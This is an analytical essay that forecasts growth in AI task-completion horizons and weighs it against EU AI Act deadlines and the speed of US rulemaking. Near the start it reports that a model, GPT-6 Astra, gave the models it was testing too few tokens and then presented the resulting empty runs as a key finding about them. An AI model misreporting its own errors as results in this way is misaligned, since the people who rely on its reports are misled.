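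The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because they would have rejected the work or asked for revisions if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens (pieces of text), so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style. As in METR's update, the models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones.

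Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

The 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the missing items may be the hardest ones, and most of the economic value arrives when AI can do all of them and nobody needs to check the work. Epoch has seen this happen once, with a basic charting task. It dropped the task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Even if horizons double steadily, a workplace could therefore stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly.

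Naam challenged the horizon trend using OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, and the Google data from the documents released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. At 80% success, Naam's reconstructed horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. When Naam matched the comparison to the companies' own models, the ratios were smaller but still 33 and 41.

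If the opening calculation started from a 12-minute horizon instead, 16× growth would take it to 3.2 hours and 64× growth to 12.8 hours, which is less than two working days.

The 80% requirement explains part of this. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A METR-type curve with k a little under 0.6 fits success rates of 46% at about three hours and 80% at 12 minutes, and it puts the 50% horizon at just over two hours. This estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different months. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a work week is still about 18 times longer. At four months per doubling, that difference equals about 17 months of progress, slightly more than the postponement of the Annex III rules.

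OpenAI itself has described its agents in stronger terms. In September, its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks of several days and still fail more than half of those that take three hours, particularly if the multi-day tasks are well defined. Google's safety report on its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), was more cautious. It found that AI was automating some parts of the company's research and development but that humans remained involved.

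Naam discusses three objections. The first is that ECI might not be the ideal measure. He converts ECI scores into hours to get his benchmark horizons, so an error in the conversion would affect all his ratios. There is some sign of such an error. If the best 50% horizon is about a work week, the 80% horizon should be ten hours or less for any k up to 1, well below 26.7 hours.

Alternatively, Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google understate how capable the best AI is. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

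The third objection is that METR's tasks have solutions, while an employee may ask an agent for something that nobody could do with the information given. Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, the AI must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which halves the 80% horizon when k is 1. With 15% impossible tasks, the horizon falls to a quarter of its original length. With more than 20%, no AI could reach 80%. If k is between 0.6 and 1, a share between 17% and 20% would be enough to explain the entire 33-fold gap.

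This objection affects the 50% horizon much less. If 18% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, its agents would complete 56% of the possible ones that take two to four hours. Their 50% horizon would then be three or four hours, around a tenth of a work week. Impossible tasks could therefore explain the most striking ratios in Naam's article, but a large gap between benchmarks and real work would remain.

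The growth factor depends less on the size of the gap than on whether it is stable. If internal horizons were always one tenth of METR's, they would grow by the same 16× from a lower start. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than it would have on an extension of METR's trend. This is weak evidence for a slower trend, because four months is only one doubling at the headline rate, and the kinds of task that staff delegate can change in that time, perhaps towards harder ones as the agents improve. Still, it doesn't support 16×, and it is some of the only evidence on how fast horizons grow outside benchmarks.

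### What a regulator can infer from a growth factor

A regulator usually wants to know how reliable AI will be at a given task, and the growth factor can help estimate that. If the best AI of August 2026 completes a task half the time and the horizon then grows 16-fold, METR's curve gives a success rate on that task of 94% when k is 1 and 84% when k is 0.6. After 64-fold growth, the rates are 98% and 92%. These are big improvements, but someone would still have to check the work of an AI that fails one time in six. The curve may also be too optimistic at the high end, where unclear instructions and impossible requests limit success.

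The regulator can also infer that, if the trend continues, AI will complete software projects that are now far too long for it, and tests that barely challenge today's models will be too easy when the rules start to apply. Both conclusions rely on the measured relationship between how long tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds at them, and don't require capability to have a ratio scale. They hold for doubling times well above or below four months.

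Applying the factor to other fields would be a mistake, because even the ranking of models can change between fields. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra has the record score in mathematics, 170, but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. A regulator therefore can't use a 16-fold longer horizon on software tasks to predict how accurately AI will sort CVs or assess loan applicants in December 2027.

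The factor also does not measure danger. Harm depends on what people use a system for, how many use it and who checks the results, and none of these necessarily grows at the same rate as the horizon. One doubling could add an ability that matters a great deal, while several more might make no difference to a system that already does its job well. For a particular high-risk use, it would be more informative to run a test like Epoch's, with real examples of the work and the standard a human employee has to meet.

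## Will the trend last until the deadlines?

The 16× and 64× figures hold only if time horizons keep doubling every four months until December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. We can't check that yet, but we can test how accurately the formula would have predicted growth over past periods of about the same length.

According to METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes when it came out in March 2023, and o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025. The horizon grew about 35× in 25 months, which is a doubling every 4.9 months. Over the same period, it would have grown 76× if it had doubled every four months and 12× if it had doubled every seven. The period is one month longer than the gap between August 2026 and the Annex I date.

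More recent models improved faster than the formula predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours in April 2026. The horizon grew at least 16× in about 14 months, so the growth projected by December 2027 has already happened once, in slightly less time.

The table adds two periods that begin or end with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Understanding AI puts o1's horizon at about 40 minutes.

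| Period | Months | Actual growth | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | 21 | 11× | 38× | 8× |
| GPT-4 to o3 (March 2023 to April 2025) | 25 | 35× | 76× | 12× |
| o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 (December 2024 to February 2026) | 14 | 18× | 11× | 4× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview (February 2025 to April 2026) | 14 | at least 16× | 11× | 4× |

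Growth was slower than a four-month doubling time in the first two periods and faster in the last two. A forecast made in December 2024 from the growth between GPT-4 and o1 would have used a six-month doubling time and predicted 5× growth over the next 14 months. The actual growth was 18×. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, would mean 8× growth. Extrapolating the recent trend would therefore have given too low a forecast over a period shorter than the wait for either deadline, but later forecasts could err in either direction.

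In the September 2025 AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the original paper, described the exponential as a very good fit to roughly five years of data. He left open how long it would continue.

Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 is a fairer test, because she made it before the results were in. Mythos Preview passed her 20th percentile, about 15 hours, in April. By then she had already raised her guess for December to over 100 hours, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. She noted there that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

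The reported horizon of recent models is about a work week. If that is right, her first median was too low and her revision was too high. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late November 2025, so 40 hours a year later means 8× growth, or exactly three doublings of four months each. The exact match is probably partly luck, since "about a work week" is a loose figure, but four months was still a good guess for 2026.

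### What drives the trend

AI improves when companies train it with more computation and when they find ways to get more out of the same computation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes this as a product:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is an improvement in algorithms or model design. If a new method reaches the same result with half the computation, it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

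Training compute has grown roughly three- to fourfold a year. For that growth to continue from August 2026 to August 2028, the largest training runs would have to become 9 to 16 times larger. That requires chips, data centres, electricity and, above all, money. Todd's spring 2026 review of the evidence, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year. Over two years that halves the price, so 16 times the compute would cost about eight times as much. But the price rose by 30% in the four months before the review. Even if prices stayed flat, 16 times the compute would cost 16 times as much.

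Their revenue has been growing fast enough to make this plausible. The revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026, according to Todd. Most of the increase came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Even if Anthropic slowed to OpenAI's rate, revenue would grow about as fast as training compute has. If growth slowed more sharply, the companies would depend more on investors and lenders.

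Finding better algorithms takes researchers to think of them and spare compute to test them. It also gets harder over time, because researchers tend to pick the easy ones first. Companies have so far made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Cotra argues, as discussed below, that AI now supplies a large part of the extra labour.

Reinforcement learning is one of these algorithmic improvements, but it also uses a lot of compute and needs a large supply of checkable tasks to continue. Software provides plenty of these tasks, which helps explain why METR's horizons have grown so quickly. According to AXRP, METR chose software partly because AI developers concentrate on it, and Rein accepts that this can make AI look more capable than it is at other kinds of work. A company that shifted its effort away from software could slow the trend in software horizons without slowing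 AI progress as a whole.

### Was reinforcement learning a one-time boost?

Many people who expect a slowdown argue that companies can't keep increasing reinforcement learning compute as quickly as they have. Before 2024, it was only a small part of training compute, so companies could increase it very quickly without making the whole training run much more expensive. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

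As a made-up example, suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it. If a company increases its compute for reinforcement learning 40-fold a year, that share rises to 10% after one year and would reach 100% after two. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow faster than fourfold a year. If its extra growth shortened the doubling time from seven months to four, the doubling time should then return to about seven.

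If this argument is right, the slowdown should come in 2026 or 2027, before either deadline. If it started now, in December 2026, horizons would grow about 7× from August 2026 to the first deadline and 14× to the second, instead of 16× and 64×.

The 2026 data don't show a slowdown so far. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were both ahead of a four-month doubling trend, and Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of 3.6 months in November. However, Mythos Preview may be a special case. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, so Todd infers that it may be about five times larger. A company can make one unusually big jump in training compute, but then it has to wait for its budget to catch up. Such a jump would bring forward progress that would otherwise have come later.

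There is better evidence for a slowdown in the 80% horizon. In the figures Todd used, Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time but only one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Its 50% horizon was slightly above the trend, while its 80% horizon was on the trend or slightly below. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which Naam uses to argue that benchmarks overstate real-world ability, also grew slowly between June and October. So models may be gaining the ability to do much longer tasks without becoming reliable at them nearly as fast.

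The 2026 evidence counts against the claim that the boost had already ended, but not against the budget argument. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or something else may have taken over as it ran out. The main candidate is AI's own contribution to AI research.

### Is progress speeding up?

There are two possible accelerations, which are easy to confuse. The first came with reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looked for it in four measures:

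- Epoch's own index, ECI
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of several maths benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to data from the early models, checked the predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

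Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, perhaps because companies hadn't trained their models for such restricted conditions. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and maths, where reinforcement learning works best, and Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

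METR's four-month doubling time already reflects much of this first acceleration, because METR fitted it to models released since 2023. A second acceleration would be a bigger problem for the calculation, and METR reported evidence of one in November 2026.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9.

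When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that Anthropic's models may have become overfitted to the benchmarks and that its progress before October 2025 was comparatively slow. The slow earlier progress matters because a company that is behind can speed up by catching up, without the frontier advancing any faster.

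The growth factor for August 2028 depends heavily on which figure is right. If horizons had been doubling every four months, a 1.4-fold speed-up would shorten the doubling time to 2.9 months and put the factor in the hundreds. A 1.9-fold speed-up would shorten it to 2.1 months and put the factor in the thousands. However, METR's own estimate for public models is 3.6 months, which is only about 1.1 times as fast as a four-month doubling. Part of the difference may be that a trend line covering several years takes time to reflect a recent change.

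Another part may be that companies use better models internally than they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace could explain Anthropic's public models alone. The internal models don't fit that explanation, and including the recent ones raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is evidence against Todd's suggestion in the spring that Mythos was an outlier or the result of one unusually large training run. If those internal models lead to public ones, outsiders should see the faster pace during 2027.

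#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. This matters for the deadlines because a speed-up caused by AI could produce better AI, which could speed up progress further.

Cotra works out how much help researchers would need from AI to double the overall pace. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has three steps:

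1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** If training compute and algorithms each used to supply half of the growth, and compute growth hasn't changed, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
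3. **Diminishing returns.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the labour increase has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

In internal polls, some Anthropic staff put the speed-up from AI as high as 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But METR gave these answers little weight because people had hardly thought about them, and staff disagreed about AI's contribution. In the spring, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had estimated that AI multiplied labour productivity by only about 1.6, which Todd converted into a 1.2-fold speed-up of overall progress. Either AI's usefulness grew fast enough over the summer to raise that speed-up to tenfold by October, or some of these estimates are badly wrong.

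Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from settling this and make it hard to judge METR's view of what comes next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a period that ends just before the Annex III rules apply. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its conclusion deserves some weight, but readers have to trust its judgment. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

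#### Why Google found no acceleration

A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion about Google, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The article also reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment.

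The two findings could both be true. Google asked whether AI had sped up the whole research process, while AECI measures how fast test scores rise, whatever the cause. The findings also rely on different indexes and models, and Anthropic may get more out of AI than Google does. For the EU's deadlines, the fastest company matters most because the growth factor describes the best available AI, which improves faster even if only one leading company speeds up.

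Google's position may also have changed since. In late November its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International). He made the remark in an interview, and it isn't backed by measurements as the October report is.

OpenAI's view lies in between. In September, it said that AI agents were meaningfully speeding up its research, but that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than measures such as the amount of code written. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, between the two EU deadlines. If it succeeds, progress in the last five months before the Annex I rules apply could be quite different from the progress used to estimate the four-month doubling time.

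### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve?

Many things that grow exponentially at first later slow down and approach a ceiling, in an S-shaped curve. Epoch's test couldn't have found this pattern because none of its eight curves levels off. The forecasting exercise on METR's data described earlier did include one that does, and it fitted the past about as well as the others.

The mathematics explains why. Let E be the horizon on a pure exponential and K the ceiling. A standard S-curve is then

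h = E ÷ (1 + E/K)

When E is tiny compared with K, the bottom of the fraction is almost exactly 1, so h is almost equal to E. The ceiling therefore has practically no effect on the early data, and nobody can estimate it from them. The S-curve falls below the exponential by the fraction h/K, so when the horizon is at 5% of the ceiling, it is 5% below the exponential. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is far too wide to detect a 5% difference.

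The next table assumes that the best horizon was 16 hours in August 2026 and that horizons far below the ceiling double every four months. The ceilings are only illustrations.

| Ceiling | Growth in the year to August 2026 | Growth by December 2027 | Growth by August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0× | 16× | 64× |
| 3,200 hours (80 work weeks) | 8.0× | 15× | 49× |
| 320 hours (8 work weeks) | 7.7× | 9× | 15× |

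The three curves are nearly identical up to August 2026, but the last curve's growth factor for August 2028 is less than a quarter of the first curve's. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay exponential until the deadlines, though it does rule out a ceiling close to the horizons AI has already reached.

Cotra's follow-up suggests that growth in AI time horizons could speed up, rather than hit a ceiling, at a few weeks or months of work. People can rarely split a one-hour debugging job between them, but they can split a month-long software project, and they nearly always split projects that take years. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of any length, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Horizons would then grow faster than exponentially.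 Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because breaking up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

A reader of Todd's article raised a related objection. Junior programmers who get good at tasks that take several weeks don't automatically become good at planning and leading a project that takes years. Long projects may need skills that short ones don't teach, and companies can't easily train AI on long projects because each attempt takes so long to judge. These problems could slow the trend even if they didn't stop it.

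The best evidence of a ceiling in 2027 would be a doubling time that lengthens during the year. With no ceiling, the horizon grows 2.8× in each half of the year. With the 320-hour ceiling, it grows about 2.4× in the first half and 2.0× in the second. If the doubling time returned to the old seven months, the horizon would grow 1.8× in each half. That slower but still exponential growth would support the argument about reinforcement learning.

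Two half-year figures would be too noisy to distinguish between these, particularly if a major model came out just before or just after the end of June. A convincing case for an S-curve would require several new leading models, each further below the four-month line than the last. METR would have to test them all on the same tasks, including enough that are well beyond the models' horizons. Otherwise the flattening might come from the test, as it did when models outgrew METR's old tasks in 2026.

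## Why do rules take years, and when are they made quickly?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the last of its high-risk rules will apply in August 2028, more than seven years later. Even at METR's slower long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would double twelve times in that period. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which lawyers call the pacing problem.

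### The pacing problem

The best-known account of the difficulty comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, people have built industries and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. As an example of the early ignorance, Collingridge cites a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

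One of the European AI experts surveyed in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it was rushed and premature. But waiting also risks letting the market settle into an unsafe state that is even harder to change. The survey's example was large language models such as ChatGPT, which millions of people already use even though they are hard to reconcile with EU data protection law.

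Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They add that laws can also become entrenched, so a government that acts too early may be stuck with a rule that doesn't work.

Fast doubling makes the dilemma worse. Suppose researchers need two years to find out how a new model affects hiring decisions. If time horizons double every four months, those of the best models will be 64 times longer when the study comes out than when it began. The findings may still hold for the newer models, but the regulator has to argue that they do.

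Collingridge's dilemma would apply even if parliaments could pass laws overnight. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, focused more on why they can't. In a 2011 book on the pacing problem, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, he gave two reasons. Lawmakers usually write rules as if the technology would stay the same. Legislatures and agencies have also become slower to update those rules, because legislatures get deadlocked and agencies have to complete more and more procedural steps. On this account, the gap between technology and law can widen even if the technology doesn't speed up.

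Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, finds talk of a race between law and technology too vague. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she distinguishes four problems that new technology can cause for existing law, three of which have already arisen with the AI Act.

- A new activity may need a rule of its own. AI systems that create fake nude images of real people spread after the Act's adoption, and the Digital Omnibus added a ban on them.
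- It may be unclear how an existing rule applies. The Act's definition of a "safety component" left companies unsure whether their systems counted as high-risk, so the Omnibus rewrote it.
- A rule may cover too much or too little. The old definition risked covering harmless convenience features, while the 2021 draft of the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models.
- A rule may become obsolete. A British law of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, which made sense for heavy steam engines and none for cars.

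Only some of these problems get worse in proportion to AI's capabilities. A confusing definition, for example, is just as confusing when time horizons have grown 64× as when they have grown 2×.

Another expert in the survey by Ojanen and colleagues called the idea that law lags behind technology an old argument that isn't universally true. In this view, laws state what a society values and new technologies have to comply, so the law has nothing to catch up with. The expert gave data protection law and the AI Act as examples, since both are technology-neutral, meaning they regulate what a system does rather than how it works.

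I think this is right about many of the high-risk rules. A ban on discrimination in hiring still applies when CV sorters improve, and so does a duty to let a human oversee them. But before a company can test its product against a value like non-discrimination, someone has to decide what counts as discrimination in a CV sorter's results, how to measure it and how much is too much. That work depends on the technology, and it is the part of the AI Act that has fallen furthest behind.

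### The AI Act from proposal to application

The Commission drafts EU laws. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each decide on their own changes and negotiate a common text. For the AI Act, this took 39 months.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 20 |
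| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 26 |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 32 |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter on general-purpose models applies | 51 |
| 2 December 2027 | Annex III rules apply | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Annex I rules apply | 87 |

More than half of the 87 months come after the Act became law, so a faster Parliament and Council could have shortened the wait by a few years at most. Companies would still have needed time to prepare.

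The technology changed while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were, which left no obvious place for a model not built for a particular use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council agreed its position. The Council and Parliament then added the chapter on general-purpose models, as Parliament notes in its history of the Act. The chapter's duties started to apply 32 months after ChatGPT came out.

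In this case, slowness helped. If the EU had passed the Act in eighteen months, the law would have had no chapter on the most important AI models, and the EU would have needed a second law to add one. But everyone waited longer for the rest of the Act, most of which had little to do with ChatGPT.

### Why the standards were late

The Act's high-risk rules are deliberately general. For example, they require an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards that are supposed to fill in the details. Committees of experts, many of them from companies, draft them and have to reach broad agreement.

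The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's final text appeared, and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and set a new deadline of August 2025, which the two bodies also missed. CEN and CENELEC published the first harmonised standard in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work on AI systems. The other standards were still in development.

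The first standard took 41 months. It came out a year and a half after the original deadline and two months after the Annex III rules would have started to apply under the old timetable. If the rules had not been postponed, companies would have had to follow them without a harmonised standard.

Legally, they could have done so, because standards are voluntary and a company may show in some other way that its system meets the requirements. In practice this is hard. Without a standard, and the presumption of compliance that comes with it, a company has to choose its own tests, defend them and risk an authority later disagreeing. Authorities in 27 countries may also disagree with each other. For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the Act lets providers assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. Otherwise they need an outside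 body, and member states were also late in setting up the system for approving such bodies.

The European Parliament and Council argued that applying the rules in August 2026 anyway could have raised costs significantly and kept the rules from being applied effectively.

Some of the remaining work has to happen in sequence. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products must satisfy both the AI Act and their own product laws, and the Omnibus calls for standards that combine the two. The standards bodies are supposed to base those on the general AI standards, most of which don't exist yet. The Commission's guidance for such products is due by 1 August 2027. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules apply. If the monitoring guidance arrives on the last day, there will be time for most of another doubling in the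 best AI's capabilities before companies have to use the guidance.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't provide the presumption of compliance.

### How long rules take in the United States

American figures suggest that the EU isn't unusually slow. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, studied 684 federal documents on AI, including laws and bills. They mention three provisions that took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment:

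- 664 days for a fellowship programme in flood research that may involve AI
- 445 days for a law on training government purchasing staff in AI
- 435 days for a provision on systems for countering human trafficking

These are selected examples, so they don't show how long an average bill takes. They probably understate how long Congress takes to pass more ambitious bills, because none of the three places duties on AI companies and bills that never pass have no enactment time. Hung and colleagues compare these delays with the gap of less than 100 days between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

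Federal agencies write much of the detailed regulation in the US. An agency normally has to study the problem, publish a draft rule, invite public comments and respond to them before it issues the final rule. For a major rule, it also has to analyse the costs and benefits and get the rule through a White House review. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency skipped a step or justified the rule badly, so agencies spend a lot of time building their case.

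The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 16 rules from several agencies in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and found that they took about four years on average to complete, with a range from one year to nearly 14. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the standards that the federal workplace safety agency issued between 1981 and 2010, which took more than seven years on average and 19 at the longest. Both reports are old, and the first covers a small sample while the second covers one notoriously slow agency, but the main steps of the procedure haven't changed.

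If capability doubles every four months, it doubles about five and a half times in the 664 days for the flood research programme, which is 44× growth. It doubles 12 times in four years (4,096×) and 21 times in seven years (about 2,000,000×). If it doubles every seven months, it grows 9×, 116× and 4,096× over the same periods.

The larger numbers are a poor guide to what AI will be able to do, for the reasons that apply to any long extrapolation. But an agency can't solve the problem by working somewhat faster, because cutting a four-year process to three would still leave nine doublings. An agency with a process that long has to either write rules that don't depend on current capabilities or find a much quicker process.

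### How the EU changed its own law in eight months

The Digital Omnibus on AI took just over eight months from proposal to publication, about a fifth as long as the Act it amended. That is two doublings at the four-month rate. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Parliament voted for its own amendments on 26 March 2026, then replaced them on 16 June with a text it had agreed with the Council, according to the official record of the European Parliament (2026). The Council approved that text on 29 June, both institutions signed it on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

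The Omnibus passed quickly mainly because the Annex III rules would have started to apply without standards if it hadn't become law by 2 August 2026. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about the products in Annex I, according to a briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. The approaching deadline kept them under pressure to finish. To save more time, the Omnibus took effect three days after publication, on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

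It was also a relatively easy law to make, because postponing a duty doesn't require anyone to write a standard, set up an authority or redesign a product. The new ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images was harder to draft, but few politicians wanted to oppose it.

The EU still held the usual consultations. Its data protection authorities gave their opinion in January, an advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups followed in March, and another of regional and local governments in May. The last opinion came six weeks after Parliament voted on its amendments, so it had little chance to influence them.

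Companies bore much of the cost of the late decision. Until the end of July, the law in force still required them to comply by 2 August, and they couldn't safely assume that the deadline would change. Companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to, and those that had waited lost nothing, so companies may expect another postponement if the standards are late again.

Speed also limited what the Omnibus could fix. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only gained time. Raposo thinks the high-risk rules are too demanding for companies, and someone who disagrees might be glad they were kept. Either way, the disputes about the content of the rules remain, and lawmakers now have until December 2027 to deal with them.

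### How the US withdrew two AI models in a day

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

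The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had reviewed its national security concerns and that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. The episode lasted less than three weeks. At the four-month doubling rate, time horizons would grow by about 10% in that period.

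The government could act this quickly because it used a power it already had. Export control law lets the Commerce Department restrict transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners, and counts sharing it with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The current statute, which Congress passed in 2018, exempts these decisions from the usual public comment procedure and from most court review. The order also had only one recipient, so the department didn't need to write a rule for a whole industry.

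The government had no comparable power over AI models themselves. An executive order earlier that June had set up only a "voluntary framework" for the government to review frontier models. According to Just Security, a mandatory licence would have needed a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress, and courts would quickly have blocked a licence that had neither.

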